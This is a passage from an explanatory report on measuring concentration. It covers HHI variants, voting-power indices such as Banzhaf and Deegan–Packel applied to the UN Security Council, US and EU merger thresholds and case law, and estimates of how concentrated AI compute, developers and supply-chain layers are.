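Hall and Tideman (1967), in *Measures of Concentration*, set out properties that they thought every measure of concentration should have. One is that concentration should fall as the number of players rises. Another is that if every player splits into m equal parts, the measure should fall to 1/m of its value, as the HHI did when the owners left their stakes to two heirs each. Most writers also require that a transfer from a smaller player to a larger one increase the measure. The top-k share breaks this rule because a transfer between two of the leaders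 leaves it the same. Hall and Tideman nevertheless found that in practice it gave results similar to the HHI's.

The splitting rule favours squares. If an index raises each share to some power q and adds the results, splitting every player into two equal halves multiplies the total by 2^(1 − q), which is one half only if q is 2. An index based on cubes would fall to a quarter of its value.

The rule that an index should halve when every player splits in two does not settle whether to square the shares. Kvålseth (2022), in *Measurement of market (industry) concentration based on value validity*, finds no good justification for the rule and considers it unrealistic. Even people who accept the rule can avoid squares, because Hall and Tideman's own index, which weights each share by its rank, also satisfies it.

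Ahern, Kong and Yan (2024), in *The Anatomy of Concentration*, show that one can calculate an effective number with any exponent:

Effective number = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₙ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

If q is 0, this is the number of players, and if q is 2, it is 1 divided by the HHI. As q approaches 1, it approaches what Ahern and colleagues call a balanced measure, which gives equal weight to the number of players and the evenness of their shares. For the company, the values at q = 0, 1 and 2 are 4, 3.6 and 3.3. After ten newcomers arrive, they are 14, 5.5 and 4.1.

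The choice of exponent can reverse a finding. Ahern and colleagues measured employment concentration in the average American industry, counting firms with at least 20 employees. Between 1990 and 2020, the effective number of employers fell 40% with squared shares, from 46.8 to 28.0, but rose from 650 to 693 on the balanced measure. Ahern and colleagues prefer the balanced measure, partly because the HHI is more prone to error in small samples when a few firms are far larger than the rest. For questions about power, the greater weight that squaring gives to the largest players is usually an advantage, but someone who reports that concentration has risen should check whether it also rises with a lower exponent.

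Squaring also makes missing data on small players less of a problem. Suppose a source names the owners with 40% and 30% and lists the remaining 30% as "others". Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, squares only the named shares in such cases, which gives 2,500 here. This is a lower bound because it treats the others as infinitely many tiny owners. If no unnamed owner is larger than the smallest named one, the upper bound is 3,400, which assumes that one owner holds the whole 30%. If the others are two owners with 20% and 10%, the true figure is 3,000.

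### Why shares can mislead about control

The HHI is 500 for Ana's group of twenty equal members and 3,250 for the group in which Ben has eleven of the twenty votes. It stays at 3,250 if a decision takes twelve votes, even though Ben then needs an ally. It drops to 500 if ten of Ben's votes belong instead to newcomers who do whatever he tells them, and the analyst lists them as separate players.

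Kvålseth compares existing indices on the same ten shares as Ben's group, one of 55% and nine of 5%. Nine of the indices give values from 0.14 to 0.70. Kvålseth argues that the right value is 0.55, because the list lies halfway between ten equal holders, who score 0.10, and a single holder, who scores 1. On the same scale the HHI is 0.33, which Kvålseth considers too low.

Neither figure shows that Ben wins every vote. Kvålseth requires that a small change in the shares produce only a small change in the index, but control under majority rule can change abruptly. If one shareholder goes from 50% to 50.1% while thousands of tiny shareholders hold the rest, the HHI rises by about 10 points, but the others can no longer block anything.

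The HHI can fall even as one player becomes more dominant. Suppose the company with four owners issues new shares to a fifth, who then holds 45%. The others now have 22%, 16.5%, 11% and 5.5%, and the HHI falls from 3,000 to 2,933. Before the sale, the largest owner's Banzhaf measure was 5/8 under majority rule. The newcomer's is 7/8, because the newcomer can pass a proposal with the support of any one other owner. *Dynamics of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index under New Market Entries* (Naldi and Flamini, 2018) examines how large a newcomer can be before the HHI rises. If the existing owners keep their holdings, the limit is a share of 2H/(1 + H), where H is the HHI before the sale, written as a fraction. Here the limit is 46%.

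The HHI can also rise when the largest owner loses voting power. When the owners with 20% and 10% merge, the HHI rises by 400 points. The largest owner's Banzhaf measure falls from 5/8 to 1/2, the same as everyone else's, because any two of the three remaining owners now have a majority. *A New Industry Concentration Index* (Anbarci and Katzman, 2015) proposes an index that falls when only small firms merge, arguing that such mergers can make competition more balanced.

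### Concentration of voting power

Another solution is to calculate each player's power first and then measure how concentrated the power is. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, does this with the Deegan–Packel index, which dates from 1978. This index uses only minimal winning coalitions, which would lose if any member left. It treats them all as equally likely and gives their members equal shares of the prize. A player's index is the player's average share:

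DP(i) = (1/m) × Σ 1/|S|

Here m is the number of minimal winning coalitions, the sum covers those that include player i, and |S| is the number of members in coalition S.

In the game where players A, B and C have weights 50, 49 and 1, the minimal winning coalitions are A with B and A with C. A receives half the prize in both cases, so A's index is 1/2. B and C each receive half the prize in one of the two cases, so each has an index of 1/4. Abe's measure of concentration is the sum of the squared indices, 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16, or 3/8.

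The same number describes how much the minimal winning coalitions overlap. If someone picks two of these coalitions at random, possibly the same one twice, and then a random member of each, the chance of getting the same player both times is 3/8. The overlap is large when the same few players are needed in every coalition.

Abe proves that, apart from a constant multiplier, this is the only measure that satisfies four axioms:

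- If n players can act only unanimously, concentration is the same as if any one of them could act alone, since all the players are equal in both cases.
- Two players who must agree are half as concentrated as a single player who decides everything.
- Adding or removing players who can never affect a result changes nothing.
- The concentration of a game is an average over groups of k minimal winning coalitions, for some whole number k. The average gives more weight to groups whose members overlap more.

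The proof shows why the measure uses squares. If a single player who decides everything scores 1, then two players who must agree score 1/2 by the second axiom, and two players who can each act alone also score 1/2 by the first. In the latter case, the minimal winning coalitions are the two individuals, so k randomly picked coalitions overlap only if they are all the same person, which has probability 1/2^(k − 1). This equals 1/2 only if k is 2. The average therefore compares coalitions in pairs, which turns out to be the same as squaring the players' indices.

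The fourth axiom is the most open to objection. Abe shows that the sum of squared Shapley–Shubik indices satisfies the other three, so anyone who sees no reason to average in this way can use that sum instead.

The Deegan–Packel index also has a serious flaw: it can give a member with more votes a lower score. In a committee with 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 votes and a quota of 5, the member with 2 votes has an index of 0.15, while each member with 1 vote has 0.18, because the one-vote members belong to more of the minimal winning coalitions. Neither the Banzhaf measure nor the Shapley–Shubik index can rank a member with more votes below one with fewer.

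Even so, Abe's measure can detect changes that a list of resources would miss. In the country with a ruler, an AI owner, an army, officials and workers, the measure is 0.20 before AI. It rises to 0.50 if the ruler and the owner can run everything together, and to 0.25 if the state can still run the old way. An HHI based on wealth would stay the same if nobody's wealth changed.

### The United Nations Security Council

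Abe's main application is the Security Council, where a resolution needs the votes of all five permanent members and at least four of the ten temporary ones. Estimates of how much more power a permanent member has than a temporary one vary enormously between indices. Abe points out that critics of the council can choose the index that makes power look most concentrated, and its defenders the one that makes it look least concentrated. The table adds each index's sum of squares and the corresponding effective number.

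| Index | Permanent to temporary member | Sum of squares | Effective number of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | About 100 to 1 | 0.193 | 5.2 |
| Banzhaf | About 10 to 1 | 0.142 | 7.0 |
| Deegan–Packel | 2.5 to 1 | 0.0815 | 12.3 |

Abe's measure, in the last row, is 0.0815. The lowest possible value for 15 members is 1/15, or 0.0667, so the council looks only slightly more concentrated than a body of 15 equal members. On the Shapley–Shubik index, it looks about as concentrated as a body of five equal members. The Deegan–Packel index gives a temporary member the same share as a permanent member in every minimal winning coalition it joins, even though a resolution can pass without the votes of six of the ten temporary members. Because any temporary member's vote can be replaced but no permanent member's can, the Deegan–Packel figure of 0.0815 probably understates how concentrated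 power is in the council.

In 2005, Brazil, Germany, India and Japan proposed enlarging the council to 25 seats, 11 of them permanent. They did not specify how many votes a resolution would need. If a resolution still needed five permanent and four temporary members, Abe's measure would fall to about 0.042, roughly half its present value. Much of that fall would come from the larger membership, which would lower the minimum possible value to 0.04. The rest would come from the loss of the veto, since any five of the 11 permanent members would be enough.

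If instead all 11 permanent members had a veto, the measure would be 0.054, still well below today's 0.0815. But the council would be close to paralysis, passing about 0.05% of proposals if every member voted by coin flip, compared with 2.6% now.

Abe concedes that the measure gives the same result for majority rule and unanimity; a group of nine scores 1/9 under either. Abe leaves a formal measure of the difference to future work, but Coleman's "power of a body to act" already provides one.

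## Using merger-guideline thresholds and knowing what they predict

Competition authorities have used the HHI to help decide cases for more than forty years. When two competing firms want to merge, officials calculate the HHI of their market before and after the merger, and compare its level and the increase with published thresholds. They are looking for market power, a firm's ability to keep prices higher, or quality lower, than competition would normally allow.

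### The American thresholds

The US Department of Justice adopted the HHI in its 1982 guidelines and said it would probably challenge a merger that left the index above 1,800 and raised it by more than 100 points. An HHI of 1,800 is equivalent to 5.6 equal firms. A firm with 25% of sales raises the index by 100 points if it buys one with 2%.

In 1992 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share the enforcement of merger law, issued their first joint guidelines. They kept the earlier thresholds, an HHI of 1,800 and a rise of 100, and presumed that a merger exceeding both would create or strengthen market power. In 2010 the agencies loosened the thresholds to an HHI of 2,500, the level of a market with four equal firms, and a rise of 200. In 2023 they went back to 1,800 and 100, and also began to presume harm whenever the merged firm would have more than 30%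 of the market and the HHI would rise by more than 100.

The FTC's new chairman kept the tighter test after the change of administration in 2025, although many companies had expected it to be dropped. He did so in *Merger Guidelines* (Ferguson, 2025), a memo sent to his staff on 18 February. He argued that guidelines become "largely worthless to businesses and the courts" if every new administration rewrites them, and he regarded the 2023 text as mostly a restatement of earlier versions and case law. Later changes have been procedural. Law360's *FTC's Ferguson* reports that the FTC now challenges mergers only in federal court, and Law360's *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews* reports that the Justice Department has a new model agreement on the timing of reviews.

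### The European safe harbours

The European Union assesses whether a merger would significantly impede effective competition (European Commission, 2026). On 30 April 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines to replace those of 2004 and 2008. It adopted the final version on 7 December, and EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reports that it will apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027. The figures below come from the April draft, so anyone planning a merger should check them against the adopted text.

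The European Commission (2026) listed four situations in the draft that may indicate a harmless merger between competitors:

- The merging firms have a combined share below 25%.
- Their combined share is below 50% and the HHI rises by less than 150.
- The HHI after the merger is below 1,000.
- The HHI after the merger is between 1,000 and 2,000 and rises by less than 250.

The 25% and 1,000 figures are familiar, since the 2004 guidelines also used them, as Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) notes.

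The American thresholds identify mergers that are probably harmful, whereas the EU's identify those that are probably fine. EU merger law has no presumption in either direction. The Commission must show that harm is more likely than not, and the EU's courts do not require it to calculate an HHI in every case. Over the past ten years the Commission approved more than 99% of the cases it reviewed, 95% of them without conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026).

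### One merger under both sets of rules

Suppose six firms have 30%, 25%, 15%, 12%, 10% and 8% of a market, and the firms with 12% and 8% want to merge. The merger would raise the HHI by 2 × 12 × 8 = 192 points, from 2,058 to 2,250.

| Guidelines | Relevant test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US, 1992 to 2010 | Above 1,800, rise above 100 | Presumed harmful |
| US, 2010 to 2023 | Above 2,500, rise above 200 | No presumption |
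| US, since 2023 | Above 1,800, rise above 100 | Presumed harmful |
| EU draft, 2026 | Combined share below 25% | Probably harmless |

The European result is less clear than the table suggests. Under the draft, the Commission also wants substantial evidence against harm before it clears a merger that leaves the HHI above 2,000 and raises it by more than a negligible amount. But where the merged firm's share is below 25%, the Commission typically relies on substantial extra evidence before finding harm. This merger meets both descriptions, so the Commission would need substantial evidence whichever way it decided.

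The two systems conflict when a firm with 36% of a market buys one with 2%, which raises the HHI by 144. American agencies presume harm because the merged firm has more than 30% of the market and the rise is above 100. Under the European draft, the same deal falls within a safe harbour because the combined share is below 50% and the rise is below 150.

### What a presumption does in court

The American presumption comes from the Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank*. The two merging banks would have controlled at least 30% of commercial banking in the Philadelphia area. The court held that a merger which produces a firm with an undue share, and significantly increases concentration, is so likely to reduce competition that judges should stop it unless the evidence clearly shows otherwise. Judges often cite the thresholds in the guidelines but are not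 bound by them.

Most courts follow a procedure from *United States v. Baker Hughes*, a 1990 appeals court decision. The government first establishes the presumption by showing that the merger would greatly increase concentration in some market. The companies must then produce evidence that the shares give a misleading picture. If they do, the government must produce further evidence of harm, and it bears the burden of persuading the judge throughout. The presumption therefore determines which side must produce evidence next and how much, and it decides the case if the companies have none to offer.

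The government lost *Baker Hughes* despite very high concentration figures. American buyers bought only a few dozen of the underground drilling rigs at issue each year, so a handful of orders could greatly change any maker's share. The buyers were also sophisticated, and other makers could enter the market. In *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), the government relied on shares of past coal production. The Supreme Court found that these overstated the acquired company's strength, because the company had already committed most of its reserves under long-term contracts and had little coal left to compete with.

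Companies can also argue that a merger will cut costs or improve products enough to make up for the lost competition. In Europe, this defence has never been the ground for clearing a harmful merger, according to *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026), a memo by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

### Choosing the market

Calculating a market share requires defining the market first. American and European officials usually ask whether a single firm controlling every product in a proposed market could profitably raise prices by a small amount, typically 5%. If too many customers would switch to something else, the market is too narrow, so officials add the closest substitute and repeat the test.

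How the market is defined can decide a merger case. In 1997 the FTC sued to stop Staples from buying Office Depot. The two companies sold only about 5% of all office supplies, so in that market the merger would have looked trivial. The FTC argued that the right market was office supplies sold through superstores. There were three superstore chains, and in some cities the merger would have left only one. If two equal chains merge in such a city, the HHI rises from 5,000 to 10,000. The judge accepted the narrower market, partly because Staples charged more in cities where it had no rival superstore, and blocked the deal.

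The test can also go wrong when a firm is already powerful. In the 1950s the chemical company du Pont made almost 75% of the cellophane sold in the United States, but cellophane was less than 20% of all flexible wrapping. In 1956 the Supreme Court chose the wider market and found no monopoly, because buyers seemed ready to switch to other wrappings. Economists have criticised this reasoning as the "cellophane fallacy". A monopolist raises its price until customers are about to leave, so substitutes look close at that price. Testing how customers would respond to slightly worse terms than the current ones therefore tends to produce a wide market and a small share when a firm has already used its power.

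### Why the rise matters more than the level

The thresholds combine the level of concentration with the rise a merger would cause, but the basis for combining them was never very clear. In *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers*, Volker Nocke and Michael Whinston (2022) asked how much a merger would have to cut the firms' costs to leave customers no worse off. They found theoretical and empirical grounds for screening mergers by the rise alone.

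The simplest version of the argument uses a standard model in which firms choose how much to produce. Each firm's profit margin, as a fraction of the price, equals its market share divided by ε, the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%). Once two firms merge, they stop taking customers from each other, so they want a margin equal to the sum of their old ones. If costs don't fall, they get it by raising the price. The price stays the same only if the merger saves enough, and a little algebra gives the amount:

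required saving = ΔHHI / (ε × s)

The saving is a fraction of the merging firms' revenue, ΔHHI is the rise in the index in fractional form, and s is the firms' combined share. If firms with shares of 12% and 8% merge and the elasticity is 1.5, the required saving is 0.0192 / (1.5 × 0.20), or 6.4%. The formula does not include the level of the HHI, so the required saving would be the same whether one firm or eighty small firms held the other 80% of the market.

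One can use the formula to see where the thresholds would make mistakes. Suppose mergers generally save 6% of the firms' revenue.

| Merging firms | Rest of the market | Rise in HHI | HHI afterwards | Saving needed | Price | US presumption of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | Eight firms with 10% | 200 | 1,200 | 6.7% | Rises | No |
| 8% and 7% | Two firms with 45% and 40% | 112 | 3,850 | 5.0% | Falls | Yes |

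The American test gets both mergers wrong. The European draft would allow both, since each merged firm has less than 25% of the market, so it gets one right. These results assume savings of 6%, and with savings of 4% both mergers would raise prices. Nocke and Whinston concluded that the thresholds then in force, 2,500 and 200, may have been allowing harmful mergers.

Their result covers only what the merged firm does by itself. Firms can also raise prices together without any explicit agreement, which is easier when there are few of them, and this is the traditional reason for looking at the level of concentration. Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg (2017), in *Understanding the Price Effects of the MillerCoors Joint Venture*, studied the American beer market after the brewers Miller and Coors combined their US operations in 2008. Prices jumped soon afterwards, including those of the main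 rival, Anheuser-Busch. Simulations put prices 6% to 8% above those predicted by a model in which each brewer acts alone. This leaves a decent case for watching the level, though because of a different danger from the one the formula describes.

### What happened after real mergers

In *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement*, Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and David Stillerman (2023) used scanner data from American shops to track prices and quantities before and after a large set of mergers between makers of packaged goods. Prices rose by 1.5% on average and quantities fell by 2.3%, but the results varied a lot between mergers. They also found that the antitrust agencies seemed to challenge a merger only if they expected it to raise prices by more than about 8% or 9%. Somewhat stricter enforcement would have stopped more harmful mergers while blocking few good ones, but it would have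 given the agencies much more work.

An average of 1.5% is small enough that a blanket ban on mergers would be hard to defend, but because the effects vary, agencies need some way to tell mergers apart. Barbini and Renié (2026) likewise argue in *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, a post on a consumer organisation's blog, that mergers in Europe have on average led to higher markups and less innovation. However, there are no post-merger prices for the mergers where such evidence matters most, the ones that would have raised the HHI furthest, because agencies blocked them or companies never attempted them.

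### Concentration as a result of competition

Comparing prices across markets with high and low HHIs does not show how a merger that changed the HHI would affect prices, because price and concentration both result from the same underlying conditions, such as costs, tastes and the ease of entry. Nathan Miller and a large group of other antitrust economists make this argument in *On the Misuse of Regressions of Price on the HHI in Merger Review* (2022).

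Chad Syverson (2019), in *Macroeconomics and Market Power*, adds that even the direction of the relationship between concentration and market power is uncertain. Suppose ten shops in a town each have 10% of sales, giving an HHI of 1,000. Then a website starts listing all their prices, and customers move to the cheapest shop, which ends up with 46% while the others keep 6% each. The HHI rises to 2,440, which takes the town from unconcentrated to highly concentrated by American standards, but people are paying less because competition got tougher. If the ten shops had instead secretly agreed to raise their prices by a fifth, their shares, and therefore the HHI, could have stayed the same.

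This is a serious objection to using the HHI to gauge how competitive an economy is, but a much weaker objection to merger thresholds. A merger changes who owns the firms but initially leaves costs and tastes unchanged, so it removes a competitor for reasons unrelated to customers' choices.

### The case for presumptions

A full merger investigation takes many months, and its predictions depend on estimates that the two sides' economists will dispute. *Horizontal Mergers, Market Structure, and Burdens of Proof* (Herbert Hovenkamp and Carl Shapiro, 2018) defends the presumption partly on the ground that the merging companies know the most about their own costs and plans, so they are in the best position to show that the merger will save money. The European Commission gives a similar reason for making companies prove the benefits they claim.

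In *The Structural Presumption and the Safe Harbor in Merger Review*, John Kwoka (2017) compared studies of completed mergers with the structure of the merging firms' markets. He found that a presumption against mergers in highly concentrated markets would rarely have condemned a harmless one. FTC economists had reasonable doubts about his sample of studies, because researchers tend to study controversial mergers. His finding is better evidence about mergers that greatly increase concentration in already concentrated markets than about mergers near a threshold.

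The presumption looks sensible as a rule about who must produce evidence, but the exact numbers are much harder to defend. No study shows that harm begins at 1,800 rather than at 1,500 or 2,200, and the agencies changed the threshold in 2010 and changed it back in 2023.

### Applying the thresholds to societal influence

The European Commission claims in the draft that merger control helps to maintain "a balance of power that is essential to democratic societies", for example by limiting media mergers to protect the diversity of information. But the Commission bases its thresholds on competition in a particular market, and using them to measure influence causes several problems.

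Ben's group showed that the HHI is a poor guide to who can decide alone, so thresholds based on it are too. Five equal voters have an HHI of 2,000, which is highly concentrated under the American guidelines. If one person holds 43% of the votes and a vast number of tiny independent holders share the rest, the HHI is lower, at about 1,850, but that person decides practically everything.

**The thresholds apply only when one firm buys another.** The Commission accepts that a company may gain market power legitimately by making better products or cutting its costs. If Ben had won his extra ten votes by persuasion, no merger rule would have applied, although the other nine would have been just as powerless. The finding that the rise in concentration matters more than its level does not carry over to other concentrations of power, because Nocke and Whinston asked what a merger adds to the power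 that already exists. Someone worried about those also needs to know how much power there was to begin with.

**Influence crosses markets.** Officials assess each market separately, although the European draft allows for links between related ones. A company that used acquisitions to reach 15% of a country's computing capacity, 15% of its news and 15% of its political advertising would be inside a safe harbour each time. Market shares can't show whether the three holdings reinforce one another, because that depends on how the company uses them.

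The cellophane mistake in market definition can also occur when measuring whether citizens depend on one AI provider. An analyst might ask whether they would switch if the service got slightly worse. If the provider has already made its service as bad as people will tolerate, many will say yes, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that they don't depend on it.

The procedure in merger guidelines applies to societal influence better than the numerical thresholds do. An analyst can set a threshold before looking at the data and, if it is crossed, require whoever holds the relevant information to provide an explanation. For example, an AI company whose share of computing capacity jumped could have to show which outsiders can still refuse its requests. Merger officials can eventually check their thresholds against prices, but nobody has a comparable record for influence, so for now any threshold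 would be a judgment about when to start asking questions.

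## Measuring who holds AI capability

A concentration figure for AI depends heavily on what the analyst counts. A company that offers an AI system needs a trained model and the chips to train and run it. The chips are often in someone else's data centre, and a handful of specialised suppliers make them. A company can have a large share of one of these layers and almost none of another. OpenAI, for example, probably used more computing power than any other AI developer at the end of 2025 but owned very little of it.

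### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had roughly a quarter, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of that compute was in chips Google designed itself.

Companies rarely disclose how many chips they own, so Epoch AI infers the numbers. Its *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch divides that half between the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the results against the companies' capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from about 11% to 13% because the lower figure implied that Meta had spent a shrinking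 part of its budget on Nvidia in 2025, which seemed unlikely. Epoch also counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, and uses simulations to account for the remaining uncertainty.

Epoch has also published a figure of about two-thirds for the same five companies, up from about 60%, so the rise is better established than the exact level.

These shares are enough for a lower bound on the HHI. If Google has 25%, the other four have 46% between them, and their squares add up to the least if each has 11.5%:

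25² + 4 × 11.5² = 625 + 529 = 1,154

The lower bound leaves out the remaining 29%, but the true HHI is probably not much higher. Suppose Microsoft owned as much as Google, Meta had the 11.5% that Epoch's estimate of its chips implies, Oracle owned nothing, and nobody outside the five had more than 5%. The HHI would still be about 1,600, below the American merger threshold of 1,800.

The five's combined share rose from 63% to 71%, so everyone else's fell from 37% to 29%. The rise would be evidence of concentration only if the five acted together, but they mostly compete.

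### Who uses them

Chip ownership is a poor guide to who builds leading AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies. Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI laboratories use, because about half of Google's capacity goes to cloud customers and both companies run large systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used at the end of 2025. The last two columns below show its median estimates as shares, based on Epoch's figure of about 16 million units for the chips then running worldwide.

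| Developer | Million H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share among the five | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| HHI | | | 2,219 | At least 325 |

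The same five estimates give an HHI of 325 if the market is all AI computing and 2,219 if it is only these five developers. By merger standards, the first market is well within the unconcentrated range and the second is highly concentrated.

The right market boundary depends on the question. A hospital that wants to run a diagnostic model can use any spare chips, so the wide market is the relevant one. Predicting who will train the next leading model requires a narrow market that includes the leading Chinese laboratories. The table omits them, so the narrow figure of 2,219 is too high. The wide figure also depends on the estimate of the world total. It is about 210 if we count all 20 million units sold, and about 580 if only 12 million were running.

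The developers' figures vary in quality. OpenAI has disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into chips by assuming that OpenAI's fleet matched what Nvidia was selling (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million units, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

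The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's reported cloud spending was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests possible reasons for the mismatch but can't say for certain what explains it. The figures for DeepMind and Meta rest partly on guesses about how the parent companies divide their chips. Still, the narrow HHI only varies between about 2,200 and 2,450 across the range of estimates for DeepMind.

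The age of these estimates is a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, more than half the chips in the world at the end of 2026 will be newer than the estimates. Anthropic's spending on compute has been quadrupling each year and OpenAI's has been tripling, so the ranking at the top may have changed too.

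### Companies or countries

Grouping the same owners by country changes the result again. The five companies, all American, hold 71%, and Chinese companies hold just over 5%. The HHI by country is therefore at least 71² + 5², or about 5,070, more than four times the lower bound for companies.

China's 5% is itself only one of several possible answers.

| What is counted | China's share |
|---|---|
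| Computing power owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| AI chips owned by Chinese companies, measured in electrical power | About 11% |
| Computing power of chip clusters located in China, May 2025 | 15% |
| Combined AI revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and China's six leading AI firms | About 9% |
| Frontier models released in 2025 | 48% |
| Activity on the OpenRouter platform, July 2026 | About 66% |

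The power-based share comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses Epoch AI's database. It is higher because China's chips do less computing per watt. The 15% is Epoch's estimate by location. The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips and foreign capacity that Chinese companies rent. By one estimate, smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, a small number compared with the world stock of about 20 million units.

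The last two rows come from Akimitsu's study of the AI supply chain. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many models, and Chinese models that anyone can download are popular there. Its data don't include people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Cheap or free models can be used heavily while earning very little revenue.

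For frontier models, Akimitsu finds an HHI of about 490 across developers and about 5,540 across countries. The country figure is based on only 23 models released between January and July 2026. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in the sample and American ones released 68. Those two countries alone contribute about 4,040 to that year's HHI. Both indices count minor and major releases equally.

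### Counting business relationships

Another approach counts business connections instead of chips. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 model developers and searched public documents month by month for news about them from November 2022 onwards. They then used a language model to extract who supplied, funded, owned or worked with whom. A manual check of 50 extracted relationships confirmed 45 in full and found one error among the other five.

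The table gives their results for established relationships between companies, with the HHI converted to the usual scale of 10,000.

| Relationships counted | Companies | Gini | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 0.835 | 200 | 51 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 540 | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 360 | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 260 | 38 |

The Gini coefficients suggest extreme inequality, while the HHIs fall far below any merger threshold. Both are correct. The Gini coefficient is high because thousands of small firms have one or two connections, and the HHI is low because even the largest companies have a modest share of the total. The top tenth of companies have 80% of all relationships, but that share is spread across about 368 of the 3,677 companies, an average of about 0.2% each.

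The low HHI is weak evidence that power over AI is widely spread, because it is based on shares of documented relationships, regardless of their size. Anthropic's agreement to rent a whole data centre from SpaceX (reportedly for up to $15 billion a year, including part of a second data centre) counts as one relationship in a given month, as does a small software firm's decision to build on someone else's model. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that weighting companies by revenue would probably raise the measured concentration.

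Their definition also seems to count each relationship towards the shares of both companies, which would mean that no company can have more than half the total. If one firm supplied all 739 others in the hardware group and nobody else supplied anything, it would have a complete monopoly, but its share would be 50% and the HHI about 2,500 instead of 10,000. An HHI of 540 on this scale therefore indicates more concentration than the same figure would on the usual scale.

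Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, since the Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share have both trended upwards. But so has the effective number of companies, which means the HHI has fallen. A stream of small newcomers would produce this pattern, as the ten new shareholders did in the four-owner company, so the pattern doesn't show whether the leaders gained any power over the rest.

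### Suppliers who can stop everyone

Counting relationships also misses companies whose few connections are essential. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but it is not among the 15 best-connected companies on the map. Cen and colleagues rank it first on a different score, for how far upstream a supplier is.

Akimitsu calculated the HHI separately for each layer of the supply chain.

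| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19%, one company | About 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63%, three companies | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74%, three companies | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57%, one company | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100%, ASML | About 10,000 |
| Gallium production | 99%, China | 9,804 |

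The index rises steadily from the models towards the raw materials. Akimitsu concludes that public debate focuses on the least concentrated end of the industry. That holds for the rows where the players are companies, but the gallium row treats countries as players. Grouping frontier model developers by country gives an HHI of about 5,540, nearly the same as the 5,562 for cobalt mining, which Akimitsu also measures by country. Part of the contrast between models and minerals therefore comes from switching the players from companies to countries.

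CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) puts the three largest cloud companies at 67% of spending, which implies an HHI of at least 1,496. Some of the company figures also depend on the source. Akimitsu gives one firm about 86% of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, while Stanford HAI puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute at a little over 60%. The gap is probably due in part to Google and Amazon building chips for their own data centres, since a count of the open market can miss these chips.

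A sole supplier's power can come mainly from its ability to cut off supply. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large price increase would hardly matter, but losing the supply altogether would. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply.

A sole supplier is critical to every group of companies that could produce advanced chips. If those chips need both ASML's machines and TSMC's packaging, either firm can stop production, but neither can make a chip alone. In Coleman's terms, each has complete power to prevent action and little power to initiate it. When different firms hold these vetoes, none can act without the others, so an HHI near 10,000 at each of several layers is quite different from one company owning everything. A veto also takes effect slowly, because chips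 already installed keep running.

A dominant position may not be permanent. China processes 93% of the world's graphite but holds 32% of the reserves, so other countries could build their own refineries, though that takes years. An analyst judging whether a position is entrenched should therefore ask how long a replacement would take, which the HHI doesn't measure.

### Rented chips and downloadable models

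Epoch AI lists SpaceX as the owner of Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, even though SpaceX rents it to Anthropic. Moving that computing power from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the table of developers would raise the HHI among the five developers from 2,219 to about 2,360, but the HHI for owners wouldn't change.

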